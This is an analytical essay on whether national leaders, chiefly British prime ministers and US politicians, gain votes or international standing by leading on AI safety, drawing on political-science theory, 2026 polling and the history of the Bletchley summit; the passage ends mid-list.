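# Political incentives for national leaders to lead on AI safety, and whether moving first wins votes

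## What leading on AI safety means and how it could win votes

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office added in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027. It is not obvious what a prime minister stands to gain from this, but votes are one of several possibilities.

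Heads of government have competed to lead on AI safety since 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, invited governments and technology firms to Bletchley Park for the first AI safety summit. Others have since hosted summits, founded testing institutes or signed laws, often advertising that they were first. Political scientists have spent half a century studying how politicians turn policy into votes, which provides established tools for judging these efforts, but the evidence on AI is recent. Most of the evidence on elections comes from the United States in 2026, and most of the evidence on standing abroad comes from Britain and the summits.

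### Terms, and three ways to lead

AI safety means work and rules meant to stop AI systems, above all the most capable ones, from causing serious harm. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one now. General-purpose systems can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating or generating images, as the Australian Government explains in introducing the *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). This definition of AI safety excludes worries about lost jobs or data centres' electricity use, though many voters would group all of these issues under "AI".

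A first mover is the government or politician that adopts a policy before its peers do, so who counts as first depends on which peers are compared. Pew Research Center (2025) described California as the first US state to regulate chatbots. That distinguishes its governor from other governors, but means less in comparison with the European Union, which had adopted its AI Act the year before.

Leaders have tried three routes. The first is hosting a summit of other governments, which brings publicity and occasionally produces something lasting. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a recurring scientific review of AI risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest edition, had an advisory panel of nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The second route is passing a law before anyone else. A law binds firms, so it creates opponents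 as well as supporters, and it can regulate chatbots, for example, without covering frontier AI. The third is building a public body that tests models, and the standard example is Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. A testing body costs money but provokes little opposition, and few voters ever encounter it. Sunak hosted a summit and founded an institute but passed no AI law, so "leading on AI safety" can describe politicians who took quite different risks.

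### What a leader may want

The simplest model of politicians assumes they have one motive. In the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik contrasts the political scientist David Mayhew's view that members of Congress single-mindedly seek re-election with Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins's view that they also want professional advancement, good policy and a majority for their party. National leaders have still more motives.

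A leader's main political incentive is votes, followed closely by approval between elections, which helps the leader pass other business and keep the job. Another is international standing, meaning the influence and esteem a country or leader has among other governments, firms and foreign publics. Leaders also want investment. As Burnham prepared to take office, UnHerd (2026) warned that the new prime minister's honeymoon would be very short without economic growth, and counted the technology sector among Britain's brightest prospects. The desire for investment can encourage or discourage leading on AI safety, since a country known for testing AI well may attract laboratories, but one known for regulating it may put them off.

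A leader may also want party unity, and supporting a cause that backbenchers already favour is an easy way to get some. Donors matter most in the United States, where much of the money moves through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leaders may also care about their legacy, though recognition can come too late to win them votes. Sunak, a Conservative, lost office in 2024. More than two years later, Burnham, a Labour prime minister, gave him credit for establishing the AI Security Institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Finally, a politician may be thinking of a later career in higher office, an international body or a company.

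These motives tend to occur together, and observers have trouble separating them even in a single case. *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*, in The Week, reports the view of Chris Smyth, Whitehall editor of The Times, that Sunak wanted three things from the Bletchley summit, only one of which had much to do with AI. Sunak wanted to move the extreme risks of AI up the world's agenda, to show that Britain had recovered from its troubles after Brexit, and to be seen at home as a technically minded leader who takes hard long-term decisions. Smyth thought this image might help even though most voters did not understand the subject.

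A leader may also act on AI safety out of sincere concern. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for the incoming team. Burnham told MPs that the change of posture followed a warning from the AI Security Institute, conversations with AI companies and a jump in AI-assisted cyberattacks. A politician would give that account whatever the motive, but the sequence fits a response to events at least as well as a plan to win votes.

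### How the office changes the incentive

A British prime minister holds office only as long as the party's MPs allow it. Voters choose local candidates, so any electoral gain goes to the whole party, while a bad run of polls can end a premiership without a general election. Approval and party unity therefore matter nearly as much as votes, and time spent on foreign projects carries political risk at home. When Burnham took over in July 2026, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) cautioned mainly that it would be difficult to balance domestic priorities against a worsening geopolitical environment. As Barker (2026) points out in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the G20 leaders do not reach Manchester until November 2027, and a prime minister has to stay in office until then to host them.

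The US Constitution bars a president who has won two elections, as Donald Trump has, from running again. Votes still matter to such a president, but indirectly, through the party's seats in Congress and a successor's prospects. Legacy and standing abroad matter more, as does the fact that voters can no longer punish the president personally.

Although governors cannot negotiate treaties or speak for the country, they can sign a law that no other state has. In doing so, they may be addressing a national audience of party activists, donors and reporters who will be assessing presidential candidates a year or two later. Many states also limit governors to two terms, which turns their attention to the next job even sooner.

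Public votes matter little to the unelected heads of international bodies, so evidence from elections barely applies to them. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, attended the Bletchley summit. Member governments choose the Secretary-General, while national leaders nominate the Commission President and the European Parliament must approve the choice. Both leaders need to look useful to governments, and AI gives their institutions a new reason to convene people.

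### Salience, credit claiming and issue ownership

Salience is how much weight an issue has when a person decides how to vote, which is separate from their opinion on it. A voter may firmly support strict rules for AI companies but vote based on the price of food, in which case AI has no salience for them. People often misread polls by confusing opinion with salience. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of American voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Because this result measures opinion, a politician who supports guardrails cannot count on winning 71% of the vote.

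Credit claiming is a politician's effort to be seen as the cause of something voters like. David Mayhew set out the standard version of the idea in *Congress* (1974). Voters will probably believe a member of Congress who claims credit for a dam in the home district, and may give the member credit even if he or she had nothing to do with it. They will not believe a member who claims to have curbed inflation, and Mayhew gives two reasons. Many legislators have a hand in any large measure, so each can claim only a fraction of it. Voters also have no easy way to check who did what, so it is sensible for them to doubt everyone.

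Heads of government avoid half of this problem. Mayhew remarks that it would be simple if Congress had one member instead of 535, because that member would get the credit for whatever the government did. A prime minister is close to being in that position. But an international agreement makes credit hard to assign again, since twenty-odd governments can all claim to have secured it. Voters also still have trouble finding out what governments have done, and if they cannot tell who got a highway built, few will be able to tell whether a testing institute made an AI model safer.

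Mayhew also describes position taking, in which a politician offers a pleasing judgment and need not show any result. Burnham's sentence about human control is an example, as are most summit speeches. Mayhew thought most members usually did best to stick to old positions, but politicians in electoral danger had reason to gamble on new issues, and their gambles showed everyone else which issues worked. Senator Warren Magnuson, for example, tried to build a reputation in consumer affairs after a surprisingly narrow win in 1962. Sunak, who in 2023 was widely expected to lose the next election, fits the type fairly well.

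Data now support the doubts Mayhew raised fifty years ago. *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness* (Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) compares the credit that members of Congress claimed on social media and in email newsletters between 2009 and 2022 with their legislative records and their approval among constituents. It also reports survey experiments in which people read messages from an invented legislator. The readers mostly believed the claims and liked the legislator better for them. Outside the experiments, members who claimed more credit had achieved more, but their approval was no higher. Simas and colleagues favour the explanation that few constituents see the claims, since probably between 1% and 5% follow their member or subscribe to the newsletter. They suggest that the claims may be aimed at interest groups, the media and other politicians. A prime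 minister gets far more news coverage than a backbencher in Congress, so the figure does not carry over directly, but the findings are still a reason not to trust experiments that put the claim in front of the voter.

Issue ownership is a party's or leader's reputation for handling an issue better than rivals. In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, John Petrocik (1996) argued that campaigns work more by directing voters' attention to certain issues than by changing their minds. In his account, candidates stress the problems their party is known for solving, and voters worried about those problems lean toward them. Petrocik tested this against news reports, the problems voters named as important, and the vote in US presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. He found that voters' concerns affected their choice even after accounting for the standard predictors.

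According to Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013), parties come to own issues by putting them first in lawmaking and spending, not by getting better results or having more popular policies. Americans consistently rated Republicans better on taxes from 1981 to 2012, for example, and the Republican lead barely moved when the Democratic president Bill Clinton cut taxes for families with children and for the working poor. A single action by the other party does little to change who owns an issue, but ownership can shift. Warner lists immigration as a Republican issue in *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions*, but Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll had Democrats ahead on it by 47% to 44%.

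No party or leader yet owns AI as a political issue, at least in the United States. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a mid-September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led by 42% to 40% on handling AI. Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac poll had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. In early October, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) put Democrats at 32% and Trump and the Republicans at 23%, with 44% trusting neither or unsure, compared with 20% on immigration. Differences in question wording probably explain part of the spread between the polls, but if one party owned the issue, it would lead in all of them. This is the best argument for moving early, because a single leader might still win voters' trust on AI.

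### A formula for the gain in votes

These ideas combine into a rough formula:

gain in vote share = W × K × N

W measures the issue's salience as the share of voters who let it affect their vote. K is the share of those voters who know what the leader did and credit the leader with it. N is the share of this last group whom the action moves toward the leader, minus the share whom it moves away. People who would have voted for the leader anyway don't add to N, even if they strongly approve of the action.

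Take an invented case with a million voters. Suppose W is 10%, so 100,000 people let AI safety affect their vote. If K is 30%, then 30,000 of them know about the leader's law or summit and give the leader credit. Say it wins over 30% of these and repels 10%, so that N is 20%. The leader gains 9,000 votes, loses 3,000 and ends up 6,000 ahead:

10% × 30% × 20% = 0.6 percentage points

If all those voters switch between the leader and the main rival, the gap between the two changes by twice as much, or 1.2 points. That is small, but Trump carried Michigan in 2016 by about 0.2 points.

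Because the three numbers are multiplied, the gain is small if any one of them is small. If K is 3%, which is within the range that Simas and colleagues give for the audience of a member of Congress, the gain falls to 0.06 points. With K and N as in the first case, a gain of 2 points would require a third of all voters to let AI safety affect their vote. N can also be negative, and then a higher K means a larger loss of votes.

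The formula assumes a fixed electorate, so it omits supporters and opponents who turn out because of the issue. It also omits donations, which can fund campaigns that win votes on other subjects or attacks on the leader. It assumes rivals won't change their positions, but a rival may adopt the leader's position and leave voters no reason to choose between the two on AI. Finally, it omits the benefit Smyth thought Sunak wanted, which was to seem generally competent to people who don't think about AI at all.

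Different guesses about these quantities lead to three views of the incentive. The first is that voters reward leaders who act, because support for regulation is now so broad that, as Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a British bill could attract supporters of both the right-wing Reform UK and the left-wing Greens. The second is that votes hardly matter, and the reward is influence over other governments and the companies that build AI. The third is that moving first hurts a leader more than it helps, because companies, donors and investors notice at once, while voters may never notice.

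## The view that voters reward leaders who regulate AI

American campaigners for AI regulation argue more openly and in more detail than anyone else that regulating AI wins votes. They have an obvious interest in politicians believing this, but they have also done much of the polling.

The AI Policy Institute, which Daniel Colson founded, uses polls to press lawmakers to guard against catastrophic risks from AI. The institute said in its January 2024 release *New Poll* that "politicians are incentivized to support AI slowdown policies" because a strong majority of voters want slowdown and regulation. Mark Beall of its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, drew a similar lesson from surveys of contested seats in the institute's *New Polling* (2026). He said that people in every political camp worry about AI and that voters "want lawmakers to act".

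Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, have put money behind this view by forming two super PACs to help elect candidates of either party who support stricter AI rules, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Their group, Public First, also has industry support. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter reported that Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, was backing Public First Action. In the November 2026 midterms, most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

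The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, makes a more partisan version of the argument. In *The AI Election* (2026), published just before the midterms, it says that "Democrats have potentially found a winning message" and warns that returning to light-touch regulation once in power would anger their supporters and hurt the party in 2028.

Put together, the argument has four steps:

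1. Large majorities of voters want binding rules for AI.
2. These majorities include supporters of both parties, so a leader who acts does not have to offend half the electorate.
3. Few politicians have given voters what they want.
4. Whoever does so first will gain a reputation on AI that rivals cannot easily take away.

### How large the majorities are

From 17 to 21 January 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters online in ten toss-up House districts. It found that 81% preferred guardrails on AI and 8% preferred no regulation. In February, it gave the same choice to 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races, and the results were almost the same.

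The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is based on its national survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The survey asked voters to choose between two options. One required companies to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, to prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. The other left all responsibility with users. Voters chose the requirement by 78% to 8%.

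Pollsters with no stake in regulation have also found large majorities in favor of more caution on AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, covers the Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. A vast majority wanted AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if that slowed development, and 81% said safety should come before innovation. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported in early October that 64% thought so. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% wanted less.

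Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, conducted the last of the autumn polls. From 19 to 22 October, it surveyed 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio (Stanciuc, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, 2026). In both states, 67% wanted "reasonable AI safety measures" even if the country sometimes lost its lead over other nations as a result. It is hard to oppose measures described as "reasonable". Inquire's memo does not name who paid for the poll.

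These results look alike until one compares the alternatives that people turned down:

| Alternative to the stricter option | Chose stricter option | Chose alternative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation (eight Senate states, February 2026) | 81% | 6% | AI Policy Institute |
| No regulation (ten House districts, January 2026) | 81% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |
| No regulation (national, June 2026) | 78% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |
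| Less regulation (national, October 2026) | 66% | 12% | Navigator Research |
| Voluntary instead of required review (national, June 2026) | 65% | 22% | AI Policy Institute |
| Innovation first, with fewer rules (Iowa, October 2026) | 67% | 24% | Stanciuc |
| Innovation first, with fewer rules (Ohio, October 2026) | 67% | 26% | Stanciuc |
| Standards led by companies, not government (national, June 2026) | 62% | 24% | AI Policy Institute |

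The lead for stricter rules shrinks from 75 points to 38 as the alternative becomes closer to what a real opponent might propose. Few politicians campaign for no regulation. A leader who regulates AI is more likely to face a rival who prefers voluntary commitments, so the lower rows are the better guide. They still show majorities of more than 60% for stricter rules.

### Whether the parties agree, and whether the demand is unmet

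Most Democrats and most Republicans want stricter government regulation of AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters found 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour, a gap of 19 points, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). The AI Policy Institute reports gaps of only two to six points on its main safety questions, which dealt with dangers such as bioweapons and loss of control. Many Republicans may dislike the word "regulation" more than they dislike rules against those dangers. In Inquire's poll, Republicans chose safety measures over fewer regulations by 56% to 38% in Ohio but only by 50% to 39% in Iowa. A Republican leader who regulates AI would therefore have the support of most of the party's voters, but a large minority would disagree.

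The evidence that politicians had failed to meet the demand was strong until about the middle of 2026. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, asked about the gap more directly and found that 76% put safety first on AI, while 55% thought Trump put innovation first.

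Money helps explain why politicians held back. Futurism (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, wrote that party strategists had advised Democrats not to antagonise pro-AI groups with more than $300 million to spend. Lundgren and Tallberg, two political scientists whose study appears below, suggest another possible reason. They found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on AI safety than everyone else, and politicians spend much of their time with such people.

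By the autumn, Tech Oversight had counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran paid advertising about tech accountability, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. It argues that campaigns test a message before spending heavily on it, so more than 130 of them would not have chosen this one unless it worked. This is better evidence than a poll in one respect, because a campaign that buys an advertisement about technology companies gives up the chance to run one on another subject. But campaigns also copy each other. Most of the advertisements tied technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and only some warned of AI's dangers, so they are weak evidence of whether AI safety itself wins votes.

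Advertisements are also position taking, in Mayhew's sense, and a candidate can promise rules without having to write them. As Sacchi and Buzzelli recount in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a frontier AI safety bill in 2024 after technology companies opposed it. Two years later, Newsom told state authorities to develop new safety proposals, possibly including a "kill switch" for frontier models. By late 2026, then, a candidate could no longer stand out just by worrying about AI, but a national leader could still be the first to sign a particular law.

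### Loaded questions and cheap agreement

Poll sponsors can raise support for a policy by choosing the question, as the AI Policy Institute's own June survey shows. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when it would operate under no AI-specific rules, but 38% when it would have mandatory safeguards. Voters preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but when the only choices were a temporary ban and no rules, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. People seem to pick whichever cautious option looks more sensible than the alternative, so a leader can learn from these results that voters want more caution, but not which law they want.

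Some questions combine two issues. In Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% of voters rate it as at least important for anyone running for president in 2028 to have a clear plan that covers both regulating AI and protecting jobs. A voter who cares only about jobs or only about rogue AI would agree.

A separate problem is that people may tell a pollster that AI should be safe without having thought about what they would give up. Several pollsters have therefore mentioned possible drawbacks of regulation. Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most preferred the rules, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though they were less keen than other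 voters. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) found Americans receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five congressional proposals it asked about.

Support for AI rules thus holds up fairly well against counterarguments. However, the downsides in these questions affect companies or the country's position in a race, not the person answering. A voter who chooses a candidate because of AI policy may also have to accept that candidate's taxes, health policy and party, which is a much bigger sacrifice.

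### Choosing between packages of rules

Researchers can get closer to a real decision with a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between packages whose features vary at random. For example, one proposed law might aim at safety and come from the government, while another aims at innovation and comes from technology firms. A single choice between them does not show which feature mattered. But if thousands of people choose between randomly assembled pairs, researchers can compare how often they pick proposals with and without a given feature. The other features balance out, so the difference measures that feature's effect.

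In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) applied this method to AI rules in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people, at least 2,000 in each country. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. The proposals varied in purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), in who developed them (governments or technology firms) and in whether they applied nationally or internationally.

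People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. Government authorship and international scope each added only about three points. The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs. Dividing 12 by the remaining 57% gives a gap of about 21 points, so people chose safety over innovation roughly 60% of the time when they had the choice. That is a clear majority, but well short of the 81% who put safety first in the Quinnipiac poll.

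The countries differed in ways that matter to leaders:

- **Safety over innovation.** The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance.
- **Government authorship.** People in Britain, China, Germany and the United States preferred rules from governments. Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.
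- **International rules.** People in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred them. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

A British prime minister who negotiates an international agreement on AI safety is offering voters something they mildly prefer to a national law. An American president who does the same gains nothing with the average voter from the agreement being international. Being seen to write the rules personally may not help a president much either, since Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts, outside both government and the AI industry, to regulate AI.

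Britain is generally the most promising country for this view. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, their 2,029 British respondents averaged 5.54, just behind China at 5.59 and ahead of the United States at 5.40. Sacchi and Buzzelli report that in a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, a majority in every country supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. The fieldwork took place in spring 2024, before the alarming events of 2026, when the subject was still getting fairly little attention. The survey also covers jobs, which matter a great deal to what people want from regulation.

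Lundgren and Tallberg also classed people as left or right by their views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and found that the two sides preferred much the same rules. This supports the claim of cross-party agreement outside the United States, but participants in the experiment evaluated policies and did not have to choose a politician.

### From liking a policy to voting for its author

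Campaigners support this view with polls that ask people how they would vote. In January 2024 the AI Policy Institute offered 1,021 voters two imaginary candidates in their own district. One supported regulating AI because of its large risks, and the other favoured a hands-off policy because of its significant potential economic benefits. The first won by 76% to 24%. The poll gave neither candidate a party or a position on any other issue. The two shares add up to 100%, so voters apparently could not answer that they did not care. In October 2026 Inquire asked people in Iowa and Ohio whether support for AI safety measures would make them more likely to back a Senate candidate, and more than seven in ten in each state said yes. The firm concluded that "candidates who champion common-sense safety measures stand to benefit".

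These poll answers don't establish that voters reward leaders who regulate AI. A loyal Democrat can truthfully say she is more likely to back a Democrat who supports AI safety, but she was going to vote for that candidate anyway, so she adds nothing to N, the net share of voters won over. The answers also don't take the other candidate's position into account. If both candidates for an Iowa Senate seat support safety measures, seven in ten voters will be "more likely" to back each of them. When Inquire asked Iowans which party they trusted on AI, they split 43% to 43%.

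Cross-party support makes the policy safe for a leader to adopt, but a rival can adopt it just as safely a month later, so moving first may bring less advantage. The question wording also prompts people to think about AI, which a campaign may not manage to do. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues that voters cared about in a September 2026 poll. The poll was commissioned for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed.

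One experiment does vary a candidate's position on AI at random. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which had already campaigned against federal preemption, meaning a national law that stops states from regulating AI. They asked each person about either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in the person's own district, and gave that candidate one of three positions:

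- making AI companies liable for harms to children
- limiting the states' power to regulate AI
- speeding up permits for power plants that serve AI data centres

People then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The party and position each person saw were chosen at random, so differences between the groups show the effect of the position rather than differences in the kinds of people in each group.

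Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties, among both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, even among Republican-leaning voters, but did not hurt them elsewhere. Toscano and Stone conclude that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials". In strongly Republican states the primary often decides the election, so the preemption result matters most to a governor or member of Congress who fears a challenger from the same party. It is much less relevant to a president, who needs votes in closely divided states.

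The experiment improves on the polls, but it still relies on people's reports about shifting their vote, which Toscano and Stone advise treating with caution. Respondents saw one candidate with one position and never had to choose between two candidates. None of the three positions involved testing frontier AI or preventing a loss of control. Protecting children from chatbots probably wins support more easily, since parents can picture the harm.

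No published experiment appears to have varied candidates' positions on AI and measured which candidate people chose. Political scientists already run conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two invented candidates whose party, experience and policies vary at random, and they could add AI policy without much difficulty. This would show how many voters a candidate's AI policy sways when they also have to consider party and the economy. The researchers could also vary whether a candidate supported regulation before or after rivals did, to test whether voters give extra credit for being first.

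## The view that the reward is influence abroad rather than votes

A leader can gain from work on AI safety even if voters never notice it. A week after the Bletchley Park summit, Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the summit was a success for Sunak, but one voters were unlikely to notice much. Gill was writing for the Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how well British governments work.

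Some people in Burnham's party share this view. In the new prime minister's first week, Coleman (2026), in *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy*, doubted that voters in Burnham's constituency were very worried about access to Fable 5, a frontier model made by Anthropic. Coleman still wanted Labour to champion safe AI, to secure Britain's "seat at the table" before others decided the country's future. On this view, K in the formula for votes is close to zero, and the leader acts to gain influence abroad, which the formula leaves out.

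American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI, so every other government has to persuade people it has no authority over. It needs to see the models before they cause trouble, and it wants a say in rules that Washington, Beijing or Brussels might otherwise write alone. Moving first helps with both. The first country to host a summit chooses the subject and the guest list and writes the first draft of whatever the guests sign. The first country to hire good testers has something to offer companies and other governments. Foreign ministers and chief executives follow this work closely, and they can reward a leader personally in ways voters cannot.

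If this view is right, leaders should prefer summits and testing institutes to laws, since a law creates opposition at home and earns little credit abroad. They should also take up the subject even when domestic polls give them no particular reason to. Britain is the best place to test this, because three prime ministers in a row have inherited or built the same assets and used them differently.

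### Bletchley Park

Sunak's guests on 1 and 2 November 2023 included Kamala Harris, then US vice president, and the heads of leading AI companies, such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. But Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only other leader from the G7, a group of large rich democracies, to attend. Gill recalls that key delegates confirmed very late and that nobody could take success for granted.

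Inviting China was the main diplomatic risk. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to object that China would not keep to anything it agreed at such a meeting. Chinese officials attended both days, although the hosts left them out of a public session on safety and security risks, according to the South China Morning Post. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called for countries to share AI knowledge and open-source technology. The controversy did not damage Sunak, partly because Musk called China's presence "essential".

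Twenty-eight countries and the EU, with both the United States and China among them, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, but it bound no one to do anything. Gill lists more concrete results:

- governments would test AI models, and developers would submit models for testing
- Britain would have a permanent AI Safety Institute
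- the scientific review of AI risk would have an international advisory panel, a British secretariat and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, in the chair
- other countries would host further summits

Gill thought this package would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible two weeks earlier. Securing the secretariat was shrewd because it kept British officials at the centre of the work whoever hosted next.

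Gill was less impressed by how other governments treated Britain. He thought they had "humoured" its hopes of global leadership as much as embraced them, and might not do so again. The US government announced its own safety institute in the same week, which started a debate about whether it had upstaged Sunak. After the summit, Sunak interviewed Musk for Musk's social media platform and did not challenge some large claims about the end of work. Gill suspected that people outside Silicon Valley would find this strange, and that it might seem to devalue the office of prime minister.

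Television news in the week of the summit prominently featured driverless cars and AI cures for cancer. This coverage suited the government, because Sunak had argued beforehand that the overarching risk was a loss of public trust that would deny people the technology's benefits. The coverage also means that voters who noticed the summit may not have connected it with safety.

### Starmer's growth agenda

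Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Two weeks after Labour won, the King's Speech set out the new government's planned laws. It said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those companies, but the list of bills included none on AI. Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, left office two years later without having introduced one.

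Starmer mostly treated AI as a source of growth. In January 2025 his government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan to attract data centres and spread AI through public services. In February it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work toward threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. In *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, Starmer (2026) began with what was already happening in Britain rather than with the future, and his first example was the town of Warrington.

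This fits poorly with the view that standing abroad is a strong incentive. Starmer inherited a respected institute and goodwill from Bletchley. A leader who strongly wanted international standing could have built on both with little effort, but Starmer chose to focus on investment. The institute survived, kept most of its budget and went on testing models, but he did little to promote it. Standing abroad therefore seems to be a reward that leaders may or may not pursue, depending on what else they want.

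### Burnham's turn

Burnham showed no early interest either. On 3 July, with the succession nearly settled, Naughton (2026) wondered in *The six principles of AI* whether the incoming prime minister had thought much about AI and remarked that "if he has, he's been keeping it to himself".

In mid-September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. A week later, on the way to the UN General Assembly in New York, Burnham told reporters that warnings from people who understood AI had made him think again. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), he did not want to be a "doom-monger" and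 planned to assure Trump that Britain's approach would be measured. He argued that Britain could act as an "honest broker" because of its ties with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of its AI Security Institute.

Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UNGA*, presented this to the assembly on 22 September as part of a national recovery. He noted that ten years had passed since Brexit and declared that "Britain is back". Three years earlier, Smyth had attributed to Sunak much the same wish to show that Britain still counts after leaving the EU. Two prime ministers from opposing parties have now used AI for this purpose, which is fairly good evidence that the motive is real and does not depend on party.

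In the AI passage of his speech, Burnham proposed "a single set of global principles and standards" and said Britain could bring countries together because of its seats on the Security Council, in the Commonwealth and in a Pacific trade pact. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump had told the same assembly hours earlier that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". Norway and Finland were meanwhile leading a separate effort to draw up global rules, supported by more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Britain did not join it, though Burnham said the G20 plan would bring such initiatives together.

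Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, called those countries Britain's "natural allies" and said Burnham should have signed. He explained that the British government wants to stay in step with Washington because it has special access to American models through the AI Security Institute. If Jones is right, the institute gives Britain influence over some governments but limits its freedom to side with others.

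Relations with Washington did not visibly suffer. The visit also produced a partnership with the United States on AI in defence, which *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) describes alongside the global rules that Trump rejects. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced both Burnham's AI diplomacy and the firing of an American torpedo from a British undersea drone. A country can apparently work closely with the United States on military AI while disagreeing with it about rules, at least while the rules are only a proposal.

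Domestic measures followed in October and November. Burnham gave Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a seat at the cabinet table. On 30 November, after AI tools helped attackers cripple the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, the prime minister announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would chair it. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham had spoken over the weekend to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and was about to speak to Altman. The Budget had put £500 million into a package covering frontier AI testing and cyber defence, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending round.

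The centrepiece was a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 leaders to agree in November 2027. It would rest on four guardrails:

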